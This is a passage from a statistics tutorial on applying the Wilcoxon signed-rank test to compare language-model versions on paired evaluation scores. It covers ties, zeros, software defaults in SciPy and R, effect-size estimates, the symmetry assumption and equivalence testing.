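For still larger samples, a normal distribution (the bell curve) is a good substitute. Rank k contributes k to the positive rank sum with probability one half and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes k/2, with a variance of k²/4. Adding these up over all the ranks gives

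mean = n(n + 1)/4, variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24.

For ten inputs, the mean is 27.5, the variance 96.25 and the standard deviation 9.81. The observed sum of 7 is 20.5 below the mean, or 2.09 standard deviations, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0367. Many programs add a continuity correction because a rank sum moves in whole steps while the bell curve is smooth. The correction treats 7 as 7.5, which raises the p-value to 0.0415.

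The next table compares these results with the exact p-value in three cases. One case is the data from Wilcoxon's 1945 paper, which the Python library SciPy uses as its worked example. The data are the height differences within 15 pairs of maize plants, each pair having one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs, and the differences in the other two have ranks 10 and 14, so the smaller rank sum is 24.

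| Data | Exact | Normal | Normal with continuity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (sum 7, ten inputs) | 0.0371 | 0.0367 | 0.0415 |
| Wilcoxon's maize (sum 24, 15 pairs) | 0.0413 | 0.0409 | 0.0438 |
| Ten inputs that all got worse (sum 0) | 0.0020 | 0.0051 | 0.0059 |

The normal approximation is good for p-values around 0.05, even with ten inputs. It is poor far out in the tail, because the true distribution ends at a rank sum of 0 while the bell curve continues. With 14 inputs that all got worse, the exact p-value is 0.00012 and the approximate one is 0.00098, eight times as large. The difference hardly matters at a level of 0.05, but it does matter when a tester runs many tests and so needs a much stricter threshold.

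In *Errors in wilcox family functions*, a February 2024 message to the developers of the statistics language R, a user reported such distorted p-values as a fault in R's version of the test. R can now apply an optional series of correction terms for the shape of the distribution. Correcting for its thinner tails lowers the 0.0059 in the last row of the table to 0.0027, much closer to the exact 0.0020. According to the R Project's *NEWS for R version 4.6.1* (2026), version 4.6.0 introduced the option with a factor missing from its formula, and version 4.6.1 fixed the error. Anyone using the option should therefore have at least version 4.6.1. With fewer than 50 inputs, there is seldom a reason to approximate.

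### Ties

In the running example, no two differences have the same size and none is zero. Scores that come from counting passes are seldom so convenient. If each mean came from 20 pass-or-fail runs, it would be a multiple of 5. Rounding the ten pairs of means to the nearest 5 gives the differences

−5, 0, 0, −10, −5, 0, +5, −10, −5, −10.

The average difference is −4.0, close to the −4.3 of the original scores, but there are now three zeros and two groups of ties.

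Leaving the zeros out for the moment, four differences have size 5 and take ranks 1 to 4. The usual rule gives each the average of those ranks, 2.5. The three differences of size 10 take ranks 5 to 7, so each gets 6. The one gain has rank 2.5, so the positive rank sum is 2.5 and the negative one is 25.5. Seven nonzero differences have 128 possible sign patterns. The positive rank sum is at most 2.5 in five of them, one with no positive ranks and four with a single positive rank of 2.5. Doubling this count for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 10/128, or 0.078.

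The result is no longer significant with the coarser scores, although the average decline barely changes. Rounding removed three inputs from the ranking and tied the single gain in size with three of the losses.

The counting works with ties as it did without them. The recursion also works if the rank of the next difference replaces n, and doubling all the ranks first makes them whole numbers. The normal approximation also has to use the tied ranks, since its mean is always half the sum of the ranks and its variance is a quarter of the sum of their squares. Here the mean is 14 and the variance is 33.25. The observed 2.5 is 1.99 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a p-value of 0.046 without the continuity correction and 0.056 with it.

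Both are well below the exact 0.078, and the first would lead the tester to declare a change. The ties leave a wide gap between possible p-values. The smallest two-sided p-value for these seven differences is 2/128, or 0.016, and the next is 10/128, or 0.078, so a p-value of 0.046 cannot occur. Ties are therefore another reason to calculate the p-value exactly.

A tie between a gain and a loss works the same way. Okumura Lab's tutorial *Wilcoxonの符号付き順位検定* uses ten values that include 0.1 and −0.1 and are otherwise positive. These two values are the smallest in size and share rank 1.5, so the negative ranks sum to 1.5. Three sign patterns have a sum that small, so the two-sided p-value is 6/1,024, or 0.0059. If the two values were not tied, the p-value would be 4/1,024 with the loss at rank 1 and 6/1,024 with the loss at rank 2.

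When tied values get average ranks, raising some of the data can weaken the evidence for an increase. The statistician John Pratt pointed this out in 1959 with the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and −4. The four tied values get rank 2.5, the 2 and the 3 get ranks 5 and 6, and the −4 gets rank 7. Fourteen of the 128 sign patterns have a negative rank sum of 7 or less, so the one-sided p-value for an increase is 0.109. Raising three of the 1s slightly, by different amounts, breaks the ties. The ranks become 1 to 7, 19 patterns have a negative rank sum of 7 or less, and the p-value rises to 0.148.

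Instead of averaging tied ranks, testers can break ties at random. The null distribution is then the same as for data without ties, but two testers with identical scores can get different p-values. Testers can also break every tie in favour of the null hypothesis, but this makes a real change harder to detect when there are many ties. Average ranks are the standard choice, and their side effect is small unless ties are common and the sample is tiny.

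### Zeros

Zeros are very common in tests of language models. In Cacioli's comparison of two Llama models, 1,048 of the 2,000 differences were zero. A zero has no sign, and Wilcoxon's 1945 paper did not cover this case. In a 1949 guide, he recommended dropping zeros before ranking, as in the calculation with rounded scores above.

Pratt showed in the same 1959 article that this can also produce contradictions. Take the 13 values

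0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

and suppose that they are differences between a new version and an old one, with positive values for improvements. Dropping the zero leaves twelve values, and the −18 has rank 12. Of the 4,096 sign patterns, 70 have a negative rank sum of at most 12, so the one-sided p-value for an improvement is 70/4,096, or 0.0171.

Lowering all 13 scores by half a point turns the zero into −0.5, which enters the ranking with rank 1. The improvements move up to ranks 2 to 12, and the −18.5 has rank 13, so the negative rank sum is 14. Of the 8,192 sign patterns, 109 have a negative rank sum of 14 or less, which gives a p-value of 109/8,192, or 0.0133. The new version does worse on every input than in the first case, yet the evidence that it is an improvement is stronger. A tester working at a level of 0.015 would declare an improvement only in the second case.

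Pratt's remedy was to include the zeros when ranking but leave them out of the rank sums. In the original data, the zero takes rank 1 and the other values take ranks 2 to 13, with −18 ranked 13. Only 49 of the 4,096 patterns have a negative rank sum of 13 or less, which gives a p-value of 0.0120. Lowering the scores raises the p-value to 0.0133, as it should. In the University of Minnesota's *General Instructions* for a set of rank-test exercises, Charles Geyer justifies the same approach by noting that zero is smaller in absolute value than any other number, so it should have the smallest rank.

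The two methods can differ noticeably in a small test. Suppose ten inputs give three zeros and seven gains or losses, all of different sizes.

| Which of the seven differences are gains | Zeros dropped | Pratt's method |
|---|---|---|
| Only the third smallest | 0.078 | 0.063 |
| Only the two smallest | 0.078 | 0.125 |

Dropping the zeros gives the seven differences ranks 1 to 7, so the largest counts seven times as much as the smallest. Pratt's method gives them ranks 4 to 10, so the largest counts only two and a half times as much, and small gains weigh more against a larger decline. With the rounded scores of the running example, both methods give a p-value of 0.078.

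The more zeros there are, the closer Pratt's method comes to counting gains and losses. On a test set like Cacioli's, if the other 952 differences were all nonzero, their ranks would run from 1,049 to 2,000, so the largest would count less than twice as much as the smallest. William Conover compared Pratt's method with dropping zeros in *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) and found that which one had more power in large samples depended on the data. Dropping zeros did better in the example with a binomial distribution, which resembles the difference between two pass counts. Pratt's method did better in an example that started from a uniform distribution.

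Either method is acceptable, but a tester with many zeros should choose one before seeing the results and report the number of zeros. If 12 of 500 inputs changed and all 12 got worse, the p-value is tiny under both methods, but it still matters that the other 488 inputs did not change.

### What SciPy and R do by default

Most testers will use a ready-made function, and the two most common ones have different defaults. The table compares the defaults in SciPy and R 4.6, released in April 2026.

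| | SciPy | R 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero differences | dropped | ranked, then left out of the sums (Pratt) in exact p-values; dropped in the normal approximation |
| Exact p-value without ties or zeros | up to 50 inputs | fewer than 50 inputs |
| Exact p-value with ties or zeros | up to 13 inputs | fewer than 50 inputs |
| Continuity correction in the approximation | no | yes |
| Rank sum in a two-sided test | the smaller one | the positive one |
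| Estimate of the size of the change | none | on request |

SciPy and R both give a p-value of 0.037 on the running example, which has no ties or zeros. On Pratt's 13 values, SciPy gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0171 and R gives 0.0120.

The larger practical difference is in tests with 14 to 49 inputs scored by pass rates, which almost always contain ties or zeros. R calculates the p-value exactly, using a version of the recursion described earlier, while SciPy falls back on the normal approximation. SciPy's documentation warns that the approximation may not be very accurate at these sizes and describes the cutoff of 13 inputs as a compromise between speed and accuracy. A tester can instead request a permutation test with random sign flips, and 100,000 flips estimate a true p-value of 0.05 to within about 0.001.

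The defaults have also changed over time, so an old p-value may not match a new one from the same data. Earlier releases of SciPy calculated exact p-values only for 25 or fewer inputs with no ties. Before version 4.6.0, R used the normal approximation whenever there were ties or zeros. For the rounded scores of the running example, the old SciPy rule gives 0.046 and the old R rule gives 0.056, while both programs now give 0.078. The p-value can also fall. When CRAN (2025), the archive of R packages, reran the exercises of a statistics textbook with the new code, the p-value for one set of tied data fell from 0.0038 to 0.00098. The new value is 2/2,048, the exact p-value for eleven inputs that all move the same way.

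From version 4.7.0, R will use Pratt's method in the normal approximation too, according to the R Project's help page *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*. Anyone who plans to repeat a comparison for years should therefore record the versions of both the statistical software and the model.

Rounding errors can also change the result without warning. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so two differences that should be equal may differ in the seventeenth decimal place, and the software then ranks them separately. In SciPy, the rounded scores give a p-value of 0.078 when entered as percentages but 0.094 when entered as fractions, with 70 and 65 becoming 0.70 and 0.65. The computed value of 0.70 − 0.65 is very slightly less than 0.05 and that of 0.75 − 0.70 is very slightly more, so the four-way tie splits into two pairs and the gain moves up from rank 2.5 to rank 3.5.

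SciPy's documentation gives a similar example with four pairs, in which rounding errors move the p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. It recommends subtracting first, rounding the differences and passing those to the function. Testing the pass counts also avoids the problem, because whole numbers have no rounding error, provided that the number of runs is the same for every input and both versions. In May, the R Project (2026) changed the default in its development version so that the test compares only the first seven significant digits when it looks for ties.

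### How large the change is

The p-value of 0.037 does not measure how much worse the new version is. The average difference, −4.3, is one measure of this, but a single extreme value can distort it. If the new version had lost 60 points on input 8 instead of 11, the average difference would be −9.2, even though the other nine differences and the signed-rank p-value would be unchanged.

The Hodges-Lehmann estimate suits the test better. To calculate it, the tester averages every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and takes the median of these Walsh averages. Ten differences give 55 averages. Here they range from −11 to +5, and their median, the 28th in order, is −4.5. If the loss on input 8 were 60 points, the estimate would move only to −5.

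This estimate is closely connected to the test. Of the 55 Walsh averages, 7 are positive and 48 are negative, and these counts equal the two rank sums. The 5-point gain on input 7 has rank 5, so averaging it with each difference of equal or smaller size, including itself, gives five positive averages. The 2-point gain adds two more in the same way. Every gain contributes as many positive averages as its rank, and every loss contributes as many negative averages as its rank.

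The Walsh averages also give a confidence interval for the true change. To check whether a change such as −6 is compatible with the data, the tester can subtract −6 from all ten differences and run the test again. The two rank sums are then the numbers of Walsh averages above and below −6. With ten inputs, the test rejects at the 0.05 level when the smaller sum is 8 or less, so a change is compatible with the data if at least nine averages lie on each side of it. The interval therefore runs from the ninth smallest average to the ninth largest, here −8 to −0.5. Its confidence level is 1 − 50/1,024, or 95.1%, provided that the differences are symmetric about their centre.

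The ten inputs are compatible with a decline of half a point, which hardly anyone would notice, and with one of eight points, which might well stop a release. The interval narrowly excludes zero, in agreement with the p-value of 0.037. R prints the estimate and the interval on request, and labels the estimate the pseudomedian. SciPy provides neither, but both take only a few lines of code.

Some papers report the rank-biserial correlation as well, or instead. It is the positive rank sum minus the negative one, divided by their total:

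(7 − 48)/55 = −0.75.

The rank-biserial correlation is −1 if every input got worse, +1 if every input got better, and 0 if the two rank sums are equal. Because it has no units, it allows a rough comparison between scores on different scales, such as ratings and token counts. It doesn't measure how much the scores changed. If all ten differences were a tenth as large, the Hodges-Lehmann estimate would shrink from −4.5 to −0.45, but the rank-biserial correlation would still be −0.75 and the p-value still 0.037. To decide whether a decline matters, a tester needs the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is in points.

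The tester should keep zeros when estimating the size of the change, even if the test drops them. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is −5 with all ten of the rounded differences, but −7.5 without the three zeros, because it then covers only the inputs with nonzero differences. In notes for the University of Minnesota, Geyer objects to software that calculates estimates and intervals differently when the data contain ties or zeros.

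## What the test assumes and what its result means

The p-value of 0.037 in the running example came from treating the sign of each difference as a fair coin toss. This calculation is correct if two conditions hold when the model's behaviour has not changed. First, the pairs must be independent, so that knowing which way one input moved does not help predict which way another moved. Inputs that share a document or a template can break this condition, and a later section deals with them. Second, each difference must be symmetric about zero, so that a gain of any given size is as likely as a loss of the same size.

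The scores need not follow a normal distribution, and the inputs need not resemble one another. One input's scores may vary by 30 points between runs while another's barely change. The p-value does not require all the differences to come from one distribution, although *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, includes this requirement. If the model's behaviour has not changed, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, whatever its size and whichever distribution it came from. Noisier inputs tend to get larger ranks, so they have more influence on the result.

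### Symmetry when nothing has changed

Two scores are exchangeable if swapping their labels leaves their joint distribution the same. Suppose both versions pass an input 60% of the time and each runs on it ten times. The probability that the old version passes six times and the new one eight times is 0.251 × 0.121, or about 3%. The probability of eight old passes and six new ones is the same. This symmetry holds for every pair of counts, so a difference in pass rate of +0.2 is as likely as one of −0.2, and likewise for differences of any other size.

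The argument also holds for pass rates other than 60% and for scores other than pass or fail. A model's answer lengths often have a long right tail, but the difference between two average lengths is still symmetric if both averages come from the same distribution and the same number of runs. A tester who asks only whether anything changed on these inputs therefore doesn't need to assume symmetry separately, provided that both versions ran equally often and under the same conditions.

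### Unequal numbers of runs

Testers often have many stored runs of the old version and few of the new one. Suppose a model shows some unwanted behaviour in 5% of its runs on every input, and an update does not change that rate. The tester has 50 old runs and makes 5 new runs for each input.

The behaviour is absent from all five runs 77% of the time, so the new rate is usually measured as zero. In 50 runs it appears at least once 92% of the time. The difference is therefore negative on about 71% of inputs, positive on about 23% and zero on the other 6%. The positive differences are larger, because a single occurrence in five runs counts as 20%, and the average difference is zero in the long run. But positive and negative signs are no longer equally likely, and the larger ranks of the positive differences make up for only part of the imbalance.

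With 100 such inputs, a signed-rank test at the 0.05 level would falsely indicate a change roughly a third of the time, by a normal approximation, and with 500 inputs more than four-fifths of the time. Nearly all of these false alarms would point to a fall. A tester checking for a rare harmful behaviour would then conclude that the update had made it rarer, which is about the worst mistake they could make. For a behaviour with a 95% rate, the error is in the opposite direction. At a rate of 50% it disappears, because both measured rates are symmetric about 0.5 regardless of how many runs they come from.

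The simplest remedy is to run both versions equally often. If the old version is no longer available, the tester can pick five of its 50 runs at random for each input and discard the rest. A shuffling test uses all the runs. For each input, the tester pools the 55 runs, deals them at random into groups of 50 and 5, and recalculates the differences and the rank sums. Several thousand repetitions show which rank sums an unchanged model would produce with these run counts, and the tester compares the actual rank sum with those. Run counts can also become unequal by accident, when some runs time out or a grading program cannot read them. The tester can check for this by counting the usable scores on each side before testing.

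### Mean, median and pseudomedian

A tester who wants to make a claim about the average change has to assume symmetry. Suppose an update lowers the scores of 80 inputs by 1 point each and raises the scores of 20 inputs by 4 points each. The losses and gains both total 80 points, so the mean change is zero.

The 80 losses share the average rank 40.5 and the 20 gains share 90.5. The positive rank sum is 20 × 90.5 = 1,810 and the negative one is 80 × 40.5 = 3,240. With no change, each sum would be near 2,525, with a standard deviation of 272. Both sums are 2.63 standard deviations from 2,525, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Each gain is four times as large as each loss, but its rank is only 2.2 times as high, so the ranks understate the gains relative to the losses.

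More data makes this worse. The table shows the same mixture at three sizes.

| Inputs | Fall by 1 point | Rise by 4 points | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

An unchanged model would hardly ever produce 80 losses and 20 gains, so the tester would be right to conclude that something changed. It would be a mistake to add that the new version is worse on average.

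The signed-rank test can also disagree with the median about the direction of a change. Suppose instead that 60 inputs rise by 1 point and 40 fall by 10. The median change is +1, but the test gives a p-value of 0.013 in favour of a fall. The test responds to the pseudomedian, which the Hodges-Lehmann estimator estimates. For a whole population of inputs, the pseudomedian is the median of the average of two differences drawn at random. Here that average is +1 in 36% of cases, −4.5 in 48% and −10 in 16%, so the pseudomedian is −4.5. The mean change is −3.4.

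If the differences are symmetric about a centre, the mean, median and pseudomedian all equal that centre, and the test is a test of all three. Otherwise the three can differ, even in sign. In the running example they are −4.3, −5 and −4.5, which is reassuringly close, though ten inputs are too few to detect a modest asymmetry.

### How the null hypothesis gets misstated

Many papers state the null hypothesis as a median difference of zero and do not mention symmetry. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the test this way. The researchers trained a small classifier to decide whether a language model should answer a question in its original language or translate it into English first, and compared accuracies on 28 combinations of language and data set. For one of their two models, the published figures show a median gain of 1.2 points over never translating but a mean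 gain of 6.8, because accuracy in Korean rose by 44 and 49 points on two data sets. The differences are therefore far from symmetric. The conclusion that the classifier did better still holds, since it was more accurate in 27 of the 28 comparisons and tied in the other. But a reader who takes the p-value as evidence about a typical gain still needs to know whether "typical" refers to the median or the mean.

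*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik et al., 2026) also gives a population median of zero as the null hypothesis, and describes the test as robust to skewed distributions. The study compared 196 linguistic features in 1,500 pairs of persuasive texts, one written by a person and one generated by a model. The test is robust to outliers, but with 1,500 pairs, skewed differences can produce a tiny p-value even when their median is zero. Skewness is not a plausible explanation for the strongest features, which differed by more than half a standard deviation, or over 20 standard errors, but it could matter for features with weak differences.

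An older R help page gave the test's null hypothesis as a median difference equal to a chosen value. The current page correctly gives it as a distribution of differences that is symmetric about that value. Li and Johnson (2014) argued that statisticians were using one name for two tests: a test of whether a distribution is symmetric, and a test of the median of a distribution already known to be symmetric. They proposed giving the tests different names.

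### How much asymmetry matters in practice

Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, measured this problem in search engine research, where a "topic" (a search need with known relevant documents) serves as the input. Urbano first reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that about half leave out the symmetry assumption. Many recommend the signed-rank test whenever data don't follow a bell curve, and lopsided data are the easiest such data to recognise. Readers therefore use the test where it is least reliable for claims about the mean. According to Urbano, Wilcoxon used ranks for a different reason, to make the arithmetic easier before there were computers.

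Urbano then calculated the skewness of the differences between 53,703 pairs of real search systems. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows as one tail becomes longer than the other. The mixture of 80 small losses and 20 larger gains has a skewness of 1.5. Urbano also simulated differences with a true mean of zero and various levels of skewness, drew 100,000 samples for each setting, and counted how often the signed-rank test gave a significant result at the 0.05 level.

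| Skewness | Roughly where this falls among real system pairs | 50 topics | 500 topics | 5,000 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25th percentile | 5.2% | 7.7% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50th percentile | 6.1% | 16% | 84% |
| 1 | 75th percentile | 9.2% | 45% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 90th percentile | 14% | 76% | 100% |

A sound test would reject a true hypothesis about the mean 5% of the time. The paired t-test, which works with the mean difference directly, stayed between 4.9% and 5.8% in all twelve cases. With 50 topics and typical skewness, the signed-rank test's rate is not far from 5%. With 5,000 topics, the signed-rank test rejects a true hypothesis about the mean most of the time.

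In earlier simulations by Javier Parapar and colleagues, the signed-rank test kept its false alarm rate at the stated level. Urbano's explanation is that they generated both systems' scores from the same model, which makes the two exchangeable. If so, both results are correct, but for different null hypotheses. Parapar's systems did not differ at all, whereas Urbano's differed in ways that averaged out to zero.

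Urbano concludes that search-engine researchers should stop using the test. That is good advice for comparing average performance across a population of inputs, at least with hundreds of inputs or more, but it does not apply to testing whether an update changed anything. With equal numbers of runs, the false-alarm rate for detecting any change stays at or below 5% at any sample size and with scores of any shape. However, a rejection shows only that the model changed and the direction of the difference in ranks. Any claim about the average needs separate evidence.

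Urbano also describes the signed-rank test as formally a test of the median, but the mixture of 60 gains and 40 larger losses shows that this is true only if the differences are distributed symmetrically.

### Testing for symmetry first

A tester learns more about whether the differences are symmetric from a histogram and a comparison of the mean, median and pseudomedian than from a formal symmetry test. With ten inputs, a symmetry test would miss all but the most extreme asymmetry, and with thousands it would flag even small departures. *Time for a change* describes the strict procedure as testing for symmetry first and using the signed-rank test only if the differences pass, but points out that a failure to reject symmetry does not prove it. Researchers usually skip this step, and the tutorial does too.

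Another approach is to repair the test. Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022), in *The robusTest package*, offer corrected versions of several classical tests for R. Their corrected signed-rank test keeps the pseudomedian as its target but drops the assumption of symmetry. It uses the share P of pairs of inputs whose two differences add up to more than zero, which should be about one half if the pseudomedian is zero. The tester then calculates

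z = √n (P − ½) / (2s)

and compares z with the bell curve. Here s is the standard deviation of a number calculated for each input: the share of all the differences that are no greater than that input's difference with its sign reversed. Under symmetry, s is close to 0.29, the value implicit in the ordinary test. The correction replaces it with an estimate from the data. (The variance estimate printed in the article lacks a factor of four that its own limit formula includes. The 2 in the formula above restores it.)

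For the 80 losses and 20 gains, the correction raises the p-value from 0.008 to 0.03. The result is still significant, as it should be, because the pseudomedian of that mixture is −1. The correction justifies claims about the pseudomedian but not about the mean. It also relies on large samples. On the ten inputs of the running example, it gives a p-value of about 0.0003, although the exact test cannot give one below 0.002 even if all ten inputs got worse. Ammous and colleagues report simulations for their other corrected tests but none for this one, so there is little evidence of how many inputs it needs.

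The signed-rank test is not a dependable test of symmetry either. Differences can be lopsided and still have a pseudomedian of zero, in which case even a huge sample may not produce a rejection. To test for symmetry, Ammous and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of the differences with that of the same differences with their signs reversed, and measuring the largest gap between the two.

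### Changes that leave the ranks balanced

Some real changes leave the differences symmetric about zero, and the signed-rank test cannot detect them however many inputs there are. In the update where five inputs rose from a pass rate of 0.4 to 0.8 and five fell from 0.8 to 0.4, all ten differences would have the same size and share rank 5.5 if the measured rates matched the true ones. Each rank sum would be 27.5 and the p-value would be 1, as it would be with 500 rises and 500 falls. Large opposite changes are common in practice, as Cacioli's comparison of two Llama models showed.

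A rerun control can reveal such changes. With ten runs per batch, two batches from the old version would differ by about 0.16 on an average input in this example, while the old and new versions would differ by about 0.4. The tester needs three batches of equal size, two from the old version and one from the new. For each input, the tester takes the absolute gap between the new batch and the first old batch, then subtracts the absolute gap between the two old batches. If nothing has changed, the new batch and the second old batch are exchangeable, so these differences are symmetric about zero and the signed-rank test is valid for them. A change on an input tends to widen the gap whether the score rose or fell, so rises and falls no longer cancel.

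The test can also miss a change in consistency. Suppose the old version scores 70 on every run of an input and the new version scores 50 or 90 with equal probability. The average of ten new runs is usually within about 6 points of 70 and is as likely to fall above it as below, so the differences between the per-input means are symmetric around zero.

To test for a change in spread, the tester calculates the standard deviation of each version's runs on each input, subtracts the old one from the new one and applies the signed-rank test to the differences. The exchangeability argument still applies, because it holds for any number calculated in the same way from two batches of equal size. In the example, the standard deviation would rise on nearly every input, and ten inputs would almost always give the smallest possible p-value of 0.002. Pass-or-fail scores have no separate spread to test,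 because the pass rate determines how much single runs vary.

### What a p-value does and does not establish

The p-value of 0.037 is calculated on the assumption that nothing changed, so it does not mean that there is a 3.7% probability that nothing changed. Suppose a team tests 100 updates, of which 90 have no effect and 10 do damage, and its test detects half of the damaging ones. At a level of 0.05, the team would expect 4.5 false alarms and 5 correct detections, so nearly half of its significant results would be wrong.

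A large p-value is even easier to misread. After rounding, the scores in the running example gave a p-value of 0.078, although the average still fell by 4 points. A tester who reported "no change" would be mistaking weak evidence of a change for evidence of no change. A team that treats a non-significant result as a pass also has an incentive to test as little as possible, because small tests rarely reach significance.

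### Showing that any change is small

No test can show that a change is exactly zero, but an equivalence test, the usual method, can show that it is smaller than some margin. The tester first chooses the smallest change that would matter, say 5 points. Unlike in an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the change is at least that large, so a tester with too little data concludes that equivalence was not shown, rather than wrongly concluding that nothing important changed.

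The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level. The null hypothesis of the first is a fall of 5 points or more, and that of the second is a rise of 5 points or more. If both tests reject, the tester may claim that the change is smaller than 5 points in either direction. A tester who does not mind an improvement needs only the first test, which statisticians then call a non-inferiority test.

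To test against a fall of 5 points in the running example, the tester adds 5 to every difference and asks whether the results lean above zero:

−2, +2, +7, −5, −1, +4, +10, −6, +1, −3.

The positive ranks sum to 30 and the negative ranks to 25. The one-sided p-value is 0.41, far above 0.05, so the data cannot rule out a fall of more than 5 points. Repeating the calculation with other margins shows that they can rule out only falls of more than 7.5 points. The data therefore show that the model changed (p = 0.037), but not whether the decline is tolerable.

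In R, the tester can enter −5 as the centre of the null hypothesis and ask for a one-sided test. In SciPy, the tester first adds the margin to the differences. The tester can also reach the same verdict from the confidence interval, without a separate test. Two one-sided tests at 0.05 correspond to a 90% interval, so a 95% interval is stricter than necessary. In the running example, the 90% interval is −7.5 to −1, which would show equivalence with a margin of 8 points but not with a margin of 5.

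A change can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues measured a 0.79-point loss of accuracy for Llama 3.1 with 8-bit working memory, which was about four standard errors from zero. The 90% interval for the loss runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so a team that had set its margin at 1.5 points could accept the change even though the loss was real.

The tester has to base the margin on how the model is used and set it before seeing the results, because it is always possible to find a margin that fits the data afterwards. A rerun control helps keep the margin realistic. If two batches from one unchanged version routinely differ by 2 points on average, the test can't establish a margin of 1 point without more runs or more inputs.

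Equivalence tests depend more heavily on symmetry than the ordinary test does. If the true change is a fall of 5 points, the two versions' scores are no longer exchangeable. The differences may then not be symmetric about −5, so the tester has to assume that they are.

The assumption fails when an update breaks a few inputs badly and barely changes the rest. Suppose 95 of 100 inputs move by less than a point in either direction, averaging zero, and the other 5 fall by 60 points, so the mean change is −3. With a margin of 2 points, the 95 stable inputs all count as evidence against a fall of 2 points or more, while the 5 broken inputs can contribute only the top five ranks, which sum to 490 out of a total of 5,050. The signed-rank test therefore rejects a fall of 2 points or more with a p-value of about 10⁻¹², although the mean fell by 3.

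In this case the pseudomedian is close to zero and most inputs are unaffected. A team that cares about typical behaviour might accept the result, but a team running a medical chatbot should not. Testers who claim equivalence based on ranks should therefore also report the mean change and the largest individual falls. If the claim is about the average, they should use a method that works with the average directly.

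## Choosing between the signed-rank test and other tests

Three other paired tests use the same ten differences as the signed-rank test. The sign test counts how many inputs rose and how many fell. The sign-flip test, which is the permutation test that Kübler and colleagues applied to GPT-OSS, compares the average difference with the averages that the same ten sizes would give if coin tosses decided their signs. The paired t-test also uses the average difference, but compares it with a theoretical curve that assumes the differences are normally distributed.

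### Four tests on the running example

Eight of the ten inputs got worse and two got better. Ten tosses of a fair coin split eight to two or more unevenly in 112 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, so the sign test's p-value is 0.109. The test treats the 1-point loss on input 6 and the 11-point loss on input 8 as equal evidence.

For the sign-flip test, the tester adds up the two gains, which total 7 points, and counts the sign patterns in which the gains total 7 or less. Only differences of 7 points or less can be gains in these patterns, and their sizes are 1 to 7, the same as their ranks. The count is therefore 19 patterns and the two-sided p-value is 38/1,024, or 0.037, as in the signed-rank test. The two tests happen to agree because in these data only the two largest differences have a size that differs from their rank.

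The t-test divides the average difference, −4.3, by its standard error. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 5.17, so the standard error is 5.17/√10, or 1.63, and the ratio is −2.63. With ten inputs, this ratio gives a p-value of 0.027.

Changing a single input shows what affects each test's result. The table also includes Darwin's data on 15 pairs of maize plants, which Wilcoxon's 1945 paper used.

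| Data | Sign test | Signed-rank test | Sign-flip test | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Input 8 loses 60 points instead of 11 | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.15 |
| Input 7 gains 60 points instead of 5 | 0.109 | 0.13 | 0.996 | 0.86 |
| Darwin's maize | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.0497 |

In the second row, the new version is worse than in the first, yet the t-test gives weaker evidence of a decline because the 60-point loss doubles the average difference but more than triples the standard deviation. In the third row, one large gain raises the average to +1.2, and the two tests of the average no longer detect a decline. The signed-rank test counts that gain only as the top rank, 10.

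The sign test has the largest p-value on the running example. It has by far the smallest on the maize, because it ignores how large the differences were in the two pairs where the self-fertilised plant was taller. *Nonparametric e-tests of symmetry* (Vovk and Wang, 2022) uses the maize data to make this contrast between the sign test and the sign-flip test, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1935 with these same plants. No test is the most cautious on all data, so a tester who runs all four and reports the smallest p-value will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. The tester has to choose a test before seeing the results, according to the question.

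### What each test is a test of

The sign test has the weakest requirement, which is that each nonzero difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. The sizes of the differences can follow any pattern. Papers that describe the signed-rank test as a test of whether the median difference is zero are describing the sign test.

The signed-rank test also needs the signs to be unrelated to the ranks, so that large differences are no more likely to be gains than small ones. The sign-flip test needs full symmetry about zero for its p-value to be exact, but with many inputs it becomes a reasonable test of whether the mean is zero even if the differences are asymmetric, because the averages produced by flipping signs then have about the right spread. The t-test is exact for normal differences, and it too becomes a test of the mean as the number of inputs grows.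 Urbano's simulations showed that the signed-rank test does not improve in this way with more inputs.

The next table shows the results of the four tests on three lopsided updates from the discussion of symmetry, each with 100 inputs. In the last update, 95 scores barely change (48 fall slightly, 47 rise slightly, and their ranks balance), and the other 5 fall by 60 points.

| Update | Mean change | Sign test | Signed-rank test | Sign-flip test | t-test |
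|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 inputs fall by 1, 20 rise by 4 | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.008 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 inputs rise by 1, 40 fall by 10 | −3.4 | 0.057 (rise) | 0.013 (fall) | under 10⁻⁶ (fall) | under 10⁻⁶ (fall) |
| 5 inputs fall by 60, 95 barely move | −3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.025 |

These p-values are all correct. In the first update, most inputs got worse but the average stayed the same. In the second, the sign test's result is in the direction of an improvement, and the other three are in the direction of a decline.

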